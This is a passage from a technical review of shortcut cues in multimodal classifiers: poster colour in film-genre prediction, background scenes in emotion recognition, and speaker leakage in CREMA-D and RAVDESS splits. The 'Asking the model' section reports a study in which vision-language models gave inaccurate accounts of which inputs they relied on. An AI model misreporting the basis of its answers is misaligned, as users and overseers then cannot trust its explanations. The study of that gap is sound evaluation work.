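2. They pair each training example with an instruction. When the training condition emphasises core evidence, the model has to predict the true genre. When it emphasises spurious evidence, the model has to predict the proxy label.
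3. Training adjusts the adapters and the network that computes the gates. An optional extra term in the loss pushes each gate in the direction the instruction calls for.
4. In testing, only the true genres count as correct.

They then measure how sensitive the model's predictions are to each gate:

RS_g = average of |∂ log p(y | x, I) / ∂g|

Here x is the film's plot and poster, I is the instruction and y is the correct label. A sensitivity of 0.16 means that opening the gate by another 0.1 changes the probability of the correct label by about 1.6% of its value, for example from 50% to 50.8% or to 49.2%. The sensitivity does not show the direction of the change, so it can be high whether the gate helps or misleads the model.

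Under neutral instructions, which favour neither kind of cue, the results were:

| Measure | MM-IMDb | CREMA-D | RAVDESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sensitivity | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Spurious sensitivity | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Core / spurious | 0.69 | 1.27 | 1.08 |

MM-IMDb is the only one of the three where the spurious gates mattered more than the core gates. The order was the same for two other models, with ratios of 0.81 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 0.71 for Gemma-3n-E4B. Chung and colleagues attribute this to the strong association between genre and poster appearance. Of their results, this one best supports the claim that genre classifiers use posters as a shortcut.

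It falls well short of showing that they rely on colour. The spurious groups cover appearance in general, along with background and demographic cues, so the 0.16 could come from the lettering or the people on the poster. The ratios for the two emotion datasets are even weaker evidence about the cues in the original claim, because the proxy labels there emphasise pitch, loudness and coarse visual attributes rather than the background or the speaker's identity. People also use pitch and loudness to judge emotion, so these cues may not be spurious.

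A bigger problem is that the model was trained to use spurious cues. Whenever the condition emphasised appearance, the training target was the proxy label, so the appearance adapters learned to predict proxy labels. Their influence under neutral instructions may be left over from this training. An ordinary classifier trained only on true genres could rely on appearance much less, or more.

The comparison between core and spurious gates also depends on an arbitrary scale. Doubling the numbers in the appearance adapter and halving its gate would leave their product and every prediction unchanged, but it would double the sensitivity to that gate. Two models with identical predictions can therefore have core-to-spurious ratios of 0.69 and 1.38, depending on the relative scale of their adapters. This measurement also leaves the poster unchanged. It tests the model's dependence on an adapter that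 its designers named "visual appearance", which may or may not handle the cues they had in mind.

A further doubt is that the model that produced the proxy labels might have recognised the films. An instruction to go by typography directs it to the title, usually the largest lettering on a poster. If it then recalls the genre of *Alien*, for example, its guess reflects the film's fame more than the typography. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not follow such prompts perfectly, and they restricted its inputs to limit the problem. The proxy labels for MM-IMDb had an agreement of 0.68 with the true genres, compared with 0.61 for CREMA-D and 0.59 for RAVDESS. They take this moderate agreement as a sign that the proxy labels are a distinct signal, but it would also be expected if the labelling model recognised some films and guessed the rest from their style.

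The paper reports a second neutral result that is hard to reconcile with the first. In a comparison of instructions, the model's sensitivity under the neutral one is 0.112 to core cues and 0.098 to spurious cues, a ratio of 1.14. Chung and colleagues don't name the dataset, but the neutral figure for core cues matches the rounded one they give elsewhere for MM-IMDb, as do the sensitivities under an instruction to focus on core cues (0.184 to core cues and 0.071 to spurious ones). If the dataset is MM-IMDb, the model depends more on spurious cues in the first result and more on core cues in the second.

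The evidence that instructions can redirect the model is better, partly because comparing the same gates under different instructions avoids the problem of scale. In that comparison, core sensitivity fell from 0.184 to 0.069 when the instruction changed from focusing on core cues to ignoring them, while spurious sensitivity rose from 0.071 to 0.153. On MM-IMDb, changing the instruction from focusing on a group to ignoring it moved the gates by an average of 0.42 for core groups and 0.47 for spurious ones. The core-to-spurious ratio was 2.47 when the adapters were grouped by meaning and 1.08 when they were grouped at random.

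Chung and colleagues also removed spurious features and checked whether the predictions stayed the same. FiLoRA's predictions were more stable than those of ordinary fine-tuning, a standard LoRA adapter or prompting alone. This could have been the most direct evidence that the ordinary models depended on the removed features, but the paper defines stability without explaining how the experimenters removed features from a poster. If they blanked out large areas, unstable predictions would be unsurprising and only weak evidence that the models relied on colour.

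A related analysis has a similar weakness. It found that spurious features alone separate the labels of all three datasets nearly as well as core features do. But it relied on counts of the feature groups that each instruction involves, and a vision-language model wrote those instructions after receiving examples from the dataset. The result may therefore reflect what the model mentions about horror films as much as what horror posters look like.

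### Asking the model

With a vision-language model, an easier option is to ask it what it used to reach its answer. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested whether such explanations can be trusted. They gave ten models the plots and posters of 300 films from the MM-IMDb test set. The models were GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, which are proprietary, and eight open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families.

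Each model listed a film's genres and also stated which genres it would have listed with only the plot, and with only the poster. In separate runs, Javadov and colleagues then gave it only the plot or only the poster. If the model's list from the plot alone was the same as its list from both, the plot was enough. The table compares what the models stated with what they did, as a share of all combinations of film and model:

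| Input that gives the same genres on its own | Stated | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Plot only | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Poster only | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| Either one | 28.6% | 19.6% |
| Neither | 14.3% | 38.0% |

The models' self-reports overstated how often the plot was enough by itself. In the first and third rows combined, the self-reported share of films is 77.4%, while the actual share is 45.1%. For the poster, the corresponding totals are almost equal, at 36.9% and 36.5%, but the self-reports may still have identified the wrong films.

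The models were worse at predicting the effect of an input they didn't have. Given only a plot or only a poster, they predicted that adding the other would change their list for 9.6% of films (the median across models and inputs). When Javadov and colleagues added it, the list changed for 70.1%. The models could also flag their input as insufficient but seldom did. In the median case, they had flagged 13.9% of the films whose lists later changed.

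Part of this gap comes from strict scoring and the prompt wording. A list counts as changed if a single genre is added or dropped. Under a looser rule that treats lists with at least 75% overlap as unchanged, the median was still 62.9%. The prompt also included an instruction to repeat the list if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that instruction for two models raised their median prediction from 10.3% to 32.0%, still less than half the actual rate of 68.8%.

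A more serious complication is that the genre lists are unstable in general. When the open models had a single input, switching from the plain prompt to the one that asks for an explanation changed the list in about 60% of cases, even though the film and the input stayed the same. Restoring the missing input while keeping the plain prompt also changed about 60% of the lists. Some of the films in the "neither" row may therefore be there because the model's lists vary, not because it combined the plot with the poster. Javadov and colleagues accept that they can't separate the two effects. Their results are still a good reason not to rely on a model's statement that it ignored the poster or its colours.

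The experiment also shows how much these models had already learned about films. Given only the title, the eight open models reached between 60% and 93% of the F-score they got from the plot and poster together. Posters usually include the title, so a model can do well from the poster by reading the title and using what it has already learned about the film. This may help explain why Claude Sonnet 5 scored 76.8% with only the poster, compared with 70.2% with only the plot and 77.8% with both. The best poster-only model from Arevalo and colleagues had scored 42.9% on a similar measure over the full test set.

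A model of this kind may rely less on poster colour than an image classifier did in 2017, because the palette adds little when the model can already recall a famous film's genre. Obscure films and posters without a readable title would better test whether it uses colour.

Javadov and colleagues removed whole posters, so their results concern reliance on the poster image overall. Isolating the effect of colour would require testing models on recoloured posters. Neither they nor Chung and colleagues report such a test, and Arevalo and colleagues did not run one. The three groups' experiments therefore can't show how much, if at all, models rely on poster colour.

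### Whether colour belongs to the task

Even if a recolouring experiment showed that a classifier relied on the palette, it might be wrong to call this a shortcut, because designers choose colours partly to tell audiences what kind of film to expect. Nareti and colleagues treat signalling genre as a large part of a poster's purpose. The poster is often the first thing a viewer sees on a streaming service, and if it suggests the wrong genre, people who would have liked the film may skip it. The researchers want to use classifiers to check whether a poster conveys the right genres, so that its makers can redesign it if it doesn't.

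When the task is to judge what a poster communicates, colour is evidence like anything else on it, and a model that ignored a dark red palette would do worse. Some builders of genre classifiers have taken the same view and supplied colour deliberately. Mangolin and colleagues describe an earlier system that used the colour, texture, shapes and number of faces from each poster. Nareti and colleagues describe another with a special layer for extracting visual style.

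The genres in MM-IMDb, however, describe films, not posters. A distributor might give a horror film a bright poster to make it stand out, or a gentle drama a menacing one to sell more tickets. In both cases, the label would stay the same, and a model that relied on colour would be more likely to get it wrong. Chung and colleagues share this view, describing colour and typography as "not semantically central to the task".

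The task designers' intentions don't settle whether relying on poster colour is a shortcut. Arevalo and colleagues define the task as predicting genre from the plot and the poster, and they don't exclude any aspect of the poster. They also mention recommendation and information retrieval as uses for genre classifiers. Colour could be useful for both until fashions in poster design change.

How fast colour conventions change is an empirical question. Designers use colour to signal genre, and the signal works only if audiences recognise it, so studios have a reason to keep to a convention. But conventions can differ between audiences, and one that holds for American horror films of the 1980s may not hold for Korean ones of the 2010s. MM-IMDb records each film's year and language, so researchers could train a colour-only classifier on one period or language and test it on another. This would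 show whether the link between colour and genre is stable enough to be worth using.

Even if poster colour is a sensible fallback when a plot summary is vague, it shouldn't override a clear summary. If the summary describes a haunting and the model answers "comedy" because the poster is yellow, that is a mistake even if yellow posters usually signal comedy. A test for reliance on colour should therefore report results separately for films whose summaries make the genre clear.

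The poster collection of Nareti and colleagues could provide a first test of whether a classifier relies on colour, without editing any images. A film's genres stay the same across its posters, which sometimes range from dark to bright. An experimenter could add a plot summary for each film, hold it fixed, and count how often the classifier's answer changes from one poster to another. The posters also differ in their pictures and lettering, so a changed answer wouldn't prove that colour was responsible. But if the answers hardly ever changed between a film's darkest and brightest posters, it would be hard to argue that the classifier relies heavily on colour.

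## Background scenes in emotion recognition

The scene behind a person is harder to dismiss as an incidental cue than the colour of a film poster, because moving someone from a wedding to a hospital ward may well change how they feel, while recolouring a poster does not change the film's genre. Researchers in context-aware emotion recognition deliberately give their models the scene, and some of them also report that models rely on it too much.

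### Datasets that include the scene

The first large collection for this task is EMOTIC, which Kosti, Alvarez and colleagues (2020) describe in *Context Based Emotion Recognition using EMOTIC Dataset*. It has 23,571 photographs with 34,320 people marked. Some photographs come from two existing image datasets, and the rest come from Google searches that combined places and activities with words for emotions. Crowd workers ticked any of 26 emotion categories that applied "to the person in the given context". More than a quarter of the people have faces that are partly hidden or too low in resolution to read. Agreement between workers was modest, at about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

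Kosti and colleagues trained one network on the cropped person and another on the person plus the whole photograph. They scored both by mean average precision (mAP), roughly the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the 26 emotions. Adding the photograph raised mAP from 22.4% to 27.4%. Most of the largest gains were for negative emotions, such as Suffering (4.4% to 18.8%) and Sadness (6.2% to 19.7%). With a different training loss, the overall gain was only one percentage point.

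*Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Networks* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced CAER, a dataset of 13,201 clips from 79 television shows. Three annotators judged each clip with the sound on, and each clip has one of seven labels (six emotions and neutral). The paper's network processes the face and, separately, the frame with the faces hidden. It was 74.1% accurate with the face alone, 71.9% with the rest of the frame alone and 77.0% with both. Always answering "neutral" would score about 35%. *Context-Aware Academic Emotion Dataset and Benchmark* (2025) reports a larger gain on the same dataset with a newer model, whose accuracy rose from 75.4% to 81.8% when context was added.

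The 71.9% score reflects more than the background, because a frame with the faces hidden still shows posture, gestures and clothing, all of which can be good evidence of how someone feels.

### Context bias

Emotions in EMOTIC vary with the place. Kosti and colleagues found that people on ski slopes often show anticipation or excitement, and that sadness and annoyance are more common in workplaces than in sports scenes. In 2023 Yang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Context De-confounded Emotion Recognition* that such patterns mislead models, a problem they called context bias. In one of their examples, most training photographs with a lot of greenery show people with positive emotions, so a model trained on them gives positive labels to an unhappy person among trees.

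The group's longer paper, *Towards Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Debiasing from a Causal Demystification Perspective* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), tries to measure the bias. A network sorts the photographs by type of scene. For each scene type c and each emotion, the experimenters compute the entropy

H(c) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

where p is the share of examples in that scene type that have the emotion. Entropy is zero when everyone in such scenes has the emotion or nobody does. In EMOTIC this was true of about 40% of the scene types they examined for anger and 45% of those for happiness. For fear, 33% of scene types in EMOTIC and 27% in CAER-S, a set of 70,000 stills from CAER, had an entropy of 0.2 or less.

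These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose 2% of the people in a collection are angry, regardless of where they are. A scene type with only 20 people then has a 67% chance of containing no angry people, in which case its entropy is zero even though the scene has no connection with anger. Repeating the calculation with the emotion labels shuffled would show how much of the 40% to expect by chance.

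Yang and colleagues suggest that the bias may arise because annotators tend to read positive emotions into pleasant surroundings, and because photographs of happy people in comfortable places are easier to collect. EMOTIC's search terms may have added to it, since searching for a place together with an emotion tends to return stereotypical pictures. However, what a model learns from the background can be accurate, because people at celebrations are happier than people in hospital.

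### CCIM: averaging over scenes

Yang, Chen and colleagues' remedy is to add a Contextual Causal Intervention Module (CCIM) to existing emotion models. The module is based on a causal graph with five variables: the image X, features of the person S, features of the context C, the prediction Y, and a confounder Z. A confounder is a common cause that makes two things correlate, and here it is the dataset's uneven pairing of scenes and emotions. The image should affect the prediction through the person (X → S → Y) and the context (X → C → Y), but Z opens a "backdoor path", X ← Z → C → Y.

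An ordinary model in effect computes

P(Y | X) = Σ_z P(Y | X, S, C_z) P(z | X)

where z is a type of scene and C_z is the context as it would look to the model given z. The term P(z | X) gives nearly all the weight to the scene in the photograph. The adjustment replaces it with P(z), the frequency of each scene type in the training data:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, S, C_z) P(z)

Suppose that 80% of the training photographs show parties and 20% show hospital wards, and that a model gives a certain smile a 95% chance of meaning happiness at a party and a 60% chance in a ward. Without adjustment, the model predicts 60% for a photograph taken in a ward. The adjusted prediction weights each probability by that scene's share of the training photographs, so it is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88% wherever the smile occurs.

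Nobody has a list of all possible scenes, so CCIM builds one from the training data:

1. Black out the person in every training photograph.
2. Pass what is left through ResNet-152, an image network that had earlier training on a large collection of photographs of places. This turns each scene into 2,048 numbers.
3. Sort the scenes into clusters with the k-means algorithm, which puts each scene with the nearest cluster average. EMOTIC gets 256 clusters and CAER-S gets 128.
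4. Treat each cluster's average as a scene type z_i, and its share of the photographs as P(z_i).

Averaging over every scene type for every photograph would be slow, so the module uses an approximation:

output = W_h h + W_g Σ_i λ_i P(z_i) z_i

The W's are learned weights, and h is the original model's combined description of the person and the scene. Each λ_i measures how relevant scene type i is to the photograph.

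This approximation differs considerably from the adjustment formula. The photograph's own scene is still in h, and it also influences the λ's. The approximation doesn't prevent the model from relying on the scene as much as before, or more. When Yang and colleagues replaced the scene types with random numbers, the gain disappeared, so the scene types matter. But they would also matter if the module worked by giving the classifier a better description of the scene.

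CCIM raised the scores of all five models that Yang and colleagues tested. The average gain was 3.3 points of mAP on EMOTIC, 1.6 points of accuracy on CAER-S, and 2.8 points of mAP on GroupWalk, a set of 45 videos of people in public places. Their entropy analysis found more bias in EMOTIC than in CAER-S, so they conclude that the module helps more where the bias is worse. The comparison is loose, however, because mAP and accuracy are different measures.

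### CLEF: subtracting the effect of context

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) present the group's second method, CLEF (counterfactual emotion inference), in *Robust Emotion Recognition in Context Debiasing*. The method is based on their view that context is useful when a model combines it with evidence about the person, for instance to rule out unlikely emotions, but harmful when the model infers the emotion directly from it.

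To estimate the direct effect, they train a second network, the context branch, on photographs with the person blacked out. The final score for each emotion is

score = log σ(c + m) − log σ(c + m₀)

where c is the context branch's score, m is the main model's score, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The constant m₀, learned in training, stands for a main model that has seen nothing. The second term is thus what the system would predict from the context alone.

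For example, take a smiling patient in a hospital ward, with m₀ = 0:

| Emotion | Context score c | Main score m | log σ(c + m) | log σ(c + m₀) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | −2 | 1 | −1.31 | −2.13 | 0.81 |
| Sad | 2 | 0.5 | −0.08 | −0.13 | 0.05 |

"Sad" has the higher score before the subtraction, and "happy" has the higher score after it. The scene still affects the result, though. Whenever m is greater than m₀, the final score falls as c rises, so CLEF gives higher scores to emotions that the scene makes unlikely. If the context branch had no preference (c = 0 for both), the final scores would be 0.38 for "happy" and 0.22 for "sad", a much narrower lead. The main model also takes the scene as input, and the penalty may cancel, undercorrect or overcorrect its bias.

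The results for both methods, as mAP on EMOTIC and accuracy on CAER-S, are:

| Model | EMOTIC, original | With CCIM | With CLEF | CAER-S, original | With CCIM | With CLEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOT-Net | 27.9 | 30.9 | 31.7 | 74.5 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| CAER-Net | 23.9 | 26.5 | 27.4 | 73.5 | 74.8 | 75.9 |
| GNN-CNN | 28.2 | 31.7 | 32.2 | 77.2 | 78.7 | 79.5 |
| CD-Net | 28.9 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 85.3 | 86.6 | 88.4 |
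| EmotiCon | 35.3 | 39.1 | 38.1 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 90.6 |

CLEF does slightly better than CCIM on four of the five models, and CCIM does better on EmotiCon, the strongest.

The CLEF experiments also indicate how well the surroundings predict emotion. Without the main model, the system scored 19.6% on EMOTIC and 62.9% on CAER-S, apparently from the context branch alone. That branch's input excludes the person being assessed but includes anyone else in the picture, whose face may show the same mood. The CAER-S score may also reflect overlap between the training and test sets. The stills come from about 13,000 clips and were split randomly. If stills from one clip ended up in both sets, the branch could recognise the clip and copy its label.

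### Whether a higher score means less reliance on the scene

All of these results come from same-distribution tests, in which relying on the scene can raise a model's score, as poster colour did in the film example with three cues. Removing such a shortcut might therefore lower the score, but it can also raise it. Hermann and colleagues showed with backgrounds in bird photographs that a network can give an easy cue more weight than even the training data justify, and correcting that would raise accuracy on any test. CCIM and CLEF may have improved scores in this way, but extra parameters or better scene features could also explain their gains. If annotators' habits are part of the bias, as Yang and colleagues suggest, the test labels have the same bias, and a model that had overcome it would score lower for disagreeing with them.

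The results for individual emotions are puzzling. With CCIM, the five models' scores for Anticipation rose from 53–63% to 90–95%. Anticipation and Sympathy together account for roughly half to three-quarters of each model's overall gain on EMOTIC. Yang and colleagues take the jump as a sign that context bias had badly affected these categories, but their entropy analysis covered only fear, anger and happiness. Scores for anger and happiness rose in all five models, but the score for fear, which they had also identified as biased, fell in four.

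An independent test of simplified versions of CCIM and CLEF found no gain. In *A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context*, Abbas, Umair and Hameed (2026) built a model with one network for the person and another, CLIP, for the scene. CLIP had been trained on a very large set of captioned images. The plain model reached 34.5% mAP on EMOTIC, compared with 34.0% when the simplified CCIM was added and 34.4% with the simplified CLEF. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the corrections may remove information the model needs. They did not reproduce either method exactly, and because they did not repeat the runs, differences this small could be chance. Still, if context bias were lowering the plain model's score by several points, even a rough correction might have recovered some of them.

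Lee and colleagues tested their CAER-trained network on AFEW, a collection of clips from films and television. It was 38.7% accurate, compared with 77.0% on CAER. The same network trained on AFEW reached 43.1%, so most of the drop comes from AFEW being harder. Scene shortcuts might explain the remaining four points, but so might differences in labelling or camera work.

To test whether a model relies on the scene, researchers could compare its performance on groups within EMOTIC, such as happy and sad people at the seaside, and report the worst result. Another test would paste people from their original photographs into different ones, with a control in which the new scene is of the same type as the old. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) include a shifted test set in *Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention*, a study of sentiment in videos. They note that background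 colours and lighting can correlate with particular sentiments by chance, but the test shows whether a model relies on those cues only if it changes that correlation.

### When the scene is good evidence

People also use the scene to judge emotions, and they are often right to. In experiments that Chen and Whitney published in 2019, viewers of silent videos could judge how a character felt even when the character's face and body were masked. Kosti and colleagues give the example of a boy whose face seems to show surprise when it is cropped from the photograph. In the full picture, he is blowing out the candles on a birthday cake and looks happy and excited.

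In EMOTIC, the scene is also part of the task, because the annotators had to judge each person in context. One of the 26 categories, Disconnection, means a lack of interest in "the main event of the surrounding". Nobody can apply that label without knowing what the event is, so at least part of the background is relevant to the task.

Two awkward cases show where legitimate use ends. The first is a person smiling at a funeral. Suppose that 10% of people at funerals are happy, and that 80% of happy people smile but so do 10% of unhappy ones, out of politeness. The odds of happiness are then

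(10/90) × (80/10) = 0.89

or a probability of 47%. Without the scene, and assuming that happy and unhappy people are equally common, the same smile would mean an 89% chance of happiness. A sensible observer takes the funeral into account and ends up unsure. A model that says "sad" with near certainty has ignored the smile, and one that says "happy" with 89% confidence has ignored the funeral.

Background details such as balloons can justify labelling a person with a neutral expression as happy. Suppose 90% of the guests at a birthday party are happy, and 20% of happy people but 80% of unhappy people have a neutral expression. The odds that a guest with a neutral expression is happy are then (90/10) × (20/80) = 2.25, which is a probability of 69%. From the face alone, if happy and unhappy were equally likely beforehand, the probability would be 20%.

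The calculation depends on what share of party guests are happy where the model is used. If the training photographs came from searches for cheerful parties and 99% of the guests in them are happy, the model will put the chance that the same blank-faced guest is happy at 96%. It combines the evidence correctly but uses a rate of happy guests that holds only for its training set. This seems the fairest description of a scene shortcut, and it is compatible with the view that scenes are evidence.

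Whether the scene should influence the answer also depends on the task. If the task is to name the facial expression, the answers are "smile" and "neutral" in both places, and any influence of the coffin or the balloons is an error. If the task is to say what the person seems to feel, the scene is relevant. EMOTIC can't fully represent this second case because, unlike CAER, it has no neutral category. *High-Level Context Representation for Emotion Recognition in Images* (2023) warns that this omission could harm the annotations. An annotator who sees a blank face at a party has to choose some emotion, and the party suggests one.

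"Scene" also covers cues that vary in how relevant they are to a person's emotion. An observer can infer from birthday candles what is happening to the person, and replacing them with a hospital drip would change most people's judgement, while replacing a hedge with a brick wall probably wouldn't. CCIM's clusters may put both kinds of cue into the same scene type, so averaging over scene types can discard relevant cues along with irrelevant ones.

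### Multimodal language models

Newer tests examine language models that take in video and audio and describe a person's emotions in words. *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2025) introduces CA-MER, a benchmark similar to a cue-conflict test. In its three parts, the true emotion matches only the video, only the audio, or both. When the two conflicted, the models relied too heavily on the audio and missed visual cues that people could easily interpret. This is a unimodal bias, but it doesn't show that the models were misled by something irrelevant, because a voice is a legitimate sign of emotion.

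*Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to addressing irrelevant cues with its benchmark, MEP-Bench. It reports that models built for emotion often underuse the available cues, and that their reasoning becomes unfaithful when cues in different modalities are spuriously correlated. The paper proposes masking one modality during training and penalising the model for hallucinations, which suggests that models may infer what they can't see or hear from what usually accompanies it.

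A model that perceives emotions poorly would be more likely to guess them from the setting. *EmotionHallucer* (2025) found that models do best on written questions about emotions, worse on images, and worse still on audio and video. However, low accuracy on videos does not show what the models base their wrong answers on.

Telling a model how to weigh the scene can help. In *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (2025), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rated how positive people felt from their faces and their situation. Its ratings correlated with the reference ratings at 0.58 with a basic prompt for combining face and situation, and at 0.68 when the prompt also accounted for how expressive the face was. This fits the party and funeral example, where the scene should count for more when the face is hard to read.

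None of these designs isolates the background. An experimenter could do so by keeping a speaker's face, words and voice the same, replacing a kitchen with a graveyard, and checking whether the model's answer changes. The experimenter should ask for the speaker's expression in one run and likely feeling in another. Any change of answer in the first run is a mistake, but a change in the second may be reasonable because the setting can be evidence of how someone feels.

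### Why the findings do not carry over to acted recordings

If Chung and colleagues list the datasets in the same order as the cues, their claim about backgrounds in emotion recognition refers to CREMA-D. The claim does not concern EMOTIC or CAER. CREMA-D, like RAVDESS, has a uniform setting, so the background does not indicate the emotion.

Chung and colleagues' own analysis supports this. They counted descriptive tags for each dataset and found that background cues are rare in CREMA-D and RAVDESS, "consistent with their controlled recording environments". *EmotiCon* (2020), which introduced the strongest model in the CCIM and CLEF experiments, similarly predicts that a method that uses the scene will not significantly improve results on datasets without context.

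Other visual cues might still matter. In CREMA-D, Chung and colleagues found that tags for "visual surface" and "visual effects" were more closely associated with the emotion labels than tags for small facial movements. These tags could reflect lighting or image quality, or how the tagging model describes an angry face. Blacking out the actor in every CREMA-D clip and training a classifier on what remains would be a direct check. If the classifier did no better than always guessing the most common emotion, the background could not be a shortcut in that dataset.

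## Speaker identity in emotion, sentiment and sarcasm data

The clips in CREMA-D and RAVDESS show different speakers against nearly uniform backgrounds. Speaker identity is the third cue on Chung and colleagues' list, apparently with RAVDESS as the example. Networks can easily tell speakers apart by voice and face. Whether this helps them predict the label depends on whom the dataset's builders recorded and how researchers split the clips between training and testing.

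### Base rates and manner of expression

Knowing who is speaking can help a classifier in two ways. First, it can use the speaker's base rate, meaning how often each label applies to them. If a sitcom character is sarcastic in nine clips out of ten, "sarcastic" is a good guess from the character's identity alone. Second, it can use the speaker's manner of expression. A model trained on clips of someone angry may recognise that person's anger in new clips, even if they are angry no more often than anyone else.

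With y for the label, s for the speaker and x for the recording, base rates carry information when

P(y | s) ≠ P(y)

Manner can help even when everyone's base rates are equal, as long as

P(y | x, s) ≠ P(y | x)

Suppose that two actors each record the same number of calm and angry clips, at these pitches:

| | Calm | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 200 Hz | 260 Hz |
| Ben | 110 Hz | 200 Hz |

A model that uses only speaker identity is 50% accurate. A model that uses only pitch classifies the clips at 110 and 260 Hz correctly but has to guess at 200 Hz, so it is 75% accurate. A model that uses both is 100% accurate. None of this helps with a third actor unless that actor sounds like Anna or Ben.

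Each actor's base rates are almost useless for predicting emotion in RAVDESS, because every actor contributes the same set of 60 spoken performances. A model that recognised every actor perfectly but used no other information would be right 8 times in 60, or 13.3%, the same as a model that always answers "happy". In CREMA-D, too, every actor performs every emotion. But CREMA-D also has emotion ratings from crowd workers, and base rates could differ between actors if researchers used these ratings as labels instead of the intended emotions. For example, an actor with an inexpressive face would presumably collect more "neutral" votes.

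Speaker identity is therefore very unlikely to predict the emotion in RAVDESS. If the same actors appear in training and testing, though, a model could still rely on how each actor expresses emotions.

### How researchers split CREMA-D

A speaker-dependent split, unlike a speaker-independent one, has some of the same people in both the training and test sets, usually because the clips were assigned at random rather than by speaker.

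CREMA-D has no official split, and emotion recognition studies often use different actors for training and testing. *HiCMAE* (2024), which introduced an audiovisual emotion model, divides the actors into five groups and tests on each group in turn. *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) does the same and also tries to keep age, sex, race and ethnicity similar across the splits. *Beyond the Mouth* (2026) also separates the actors, even though its task is to identify which of the 12 sentences an actor spoke.

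Research on multimodal fusion, by contrast, uses CREMA-D mainly to study why joint training neglects one modality, and many of its papers split the clips at random. An influential example is *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (2022), which introduced the OGM-GE training method. Its experiments randomly divided CREMA-D into 6,698 clips for training and validation and 744 for testing. Each of the 91 actors has about 82 clips, so on average 74 fall on the training side and 8 in the test set. It is therefore virtually certain that the model has already encountered every actor in the test set. Papers were still using random splits of the same size three years later, including *Adaptive Redundancy Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Refinement* (2025).

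Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, point out that the dataset's own repository includes instructions to keep subjects separate. They add that the OGM split has no validation set, so researchers who use it choose their settings on the test clips.

It is harder to tell how much the random split has inflated scores. Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, conclude that it did inflate them, and they reran several fusion methods on a clean split from the original code. Their results can be set beside those of 2022:

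| Method | Random split, 2022 | Clean split, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fusion | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| OGM (without the added noise in 2022) | 59.0% | 56.7% |

OGM beat plain fusion by 7.3 points on the random split and tied with it on the clean one. The two sets of experiments must differ in more than the split, because plain fusion did better on the clean split, which should be harder. OGM may have only helped the model exploit familiar actors, or the later baseline may have been better trained, leaving OGM nothing to fix. Distinguishing these explanations would require running the same code on both splits.

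*Rethinking Multimodal Learning from the Perspective of Mitigating Classification Ability Disproportion* (2025) introduced a newer method, AUG, and included an extra test with 63 actors for training, 14 for validation and 14 for testing. AUG still beat the methods it was compared with. Burenko and Vetrov also found it the best of the fusion methods on their clean split, at 65.0%. However, when Rheude and colleagues separated the actors and tuned every method with similar care, a simple fusion model matched or exceeded AUG. They changed the split and the tuning together, but since AUG kept its lead over other methods on two clean splits, careful tuning of the simple model seems a likelier explanation than the loss of familiar actors.

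### Familiar and unfamiliar actors in RAVDESS

RAVDESS has properly paired results, but only for sound. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) trained seven models from five speech emotion recognition papers under two conditions. In one, they split the clips at random. In the other, they held out four of the 24 actors for testing and one for validation, and did this six times so that every actor appeared in the test set. Guessing would be right about 12.5% of the time.

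| Model | Familiar actors | New actors | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained speech encoder (wav2vec 2.0) | 84.7% | 70.8% | 14.0 |
| Recurrent network | 74.2% | 52.1% | 22.0 |
| Vision transformer on pictures of the sound | 52.4% | 38.5% | 13.9 |
| EmoFormer | 91.5% | 55.2% | 36.3 |
| Convolutional network (average of three versions) | 83.3% | 38.7% | 44.6 |

Testing on new actors changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. EmoFormer is the best model on familiar actors but scores 16 points below the pretrained encoder on new ones.

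The last two rows overstate the effect of familiar actors. Those models train on extra copies of the clips with altered pitch, speed or background noise, and the researchers who introduced them made the copies before splitting the data. Baah-Mensah and Owusu did the same in the random condition, so the training set could contain a slightly altered copy of a test clip. In the condition with new actors, they altered only the training clips. The first three models use no such copies, so their drops of 14 to 22 points are a better estimate of the effect.

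Part of those drops may come from losing the chance to match near-identical recordings. RAVDESS has two takes of every performance, with the same actor, sentence, emotion and intensity. If 80% of the clips go into training at random, a test clip's other take will be among them about 80% of the time. A model could then find the most similar training clip and copy its label. Training on one of the two sentences and testing on the other, with the same actors, would show how much a model gains from learning an actor's manner when it can't match takes.

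Baah-Mensah and Owusu conclude that most of the published performance on acted recordings comes from recognising the speaker rather than the emotion. That can't be true of RAVDESS, where perfect speaker recognition alone would give 13.3% accuracy. The models must be using cues related to emotion, but these cues are partly specific to the actors they trained on, as in the example of Anna and Ben. The pretrained encoder, which had already trained on 960 hours of speech from many speakers, kept 84% of its accuracy with new actors.

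Having few speakers in a dataset is another reason for poor results on new people. The same encoder lost 7 points on EMO-DB, which has 10 speakers, and 26 on SAVEE, which has 4. But the number of speakers doesn't explain everything, since EmoFormer lost 31 points on EARS, which has 107 speakers (again with altered copies made before the split).

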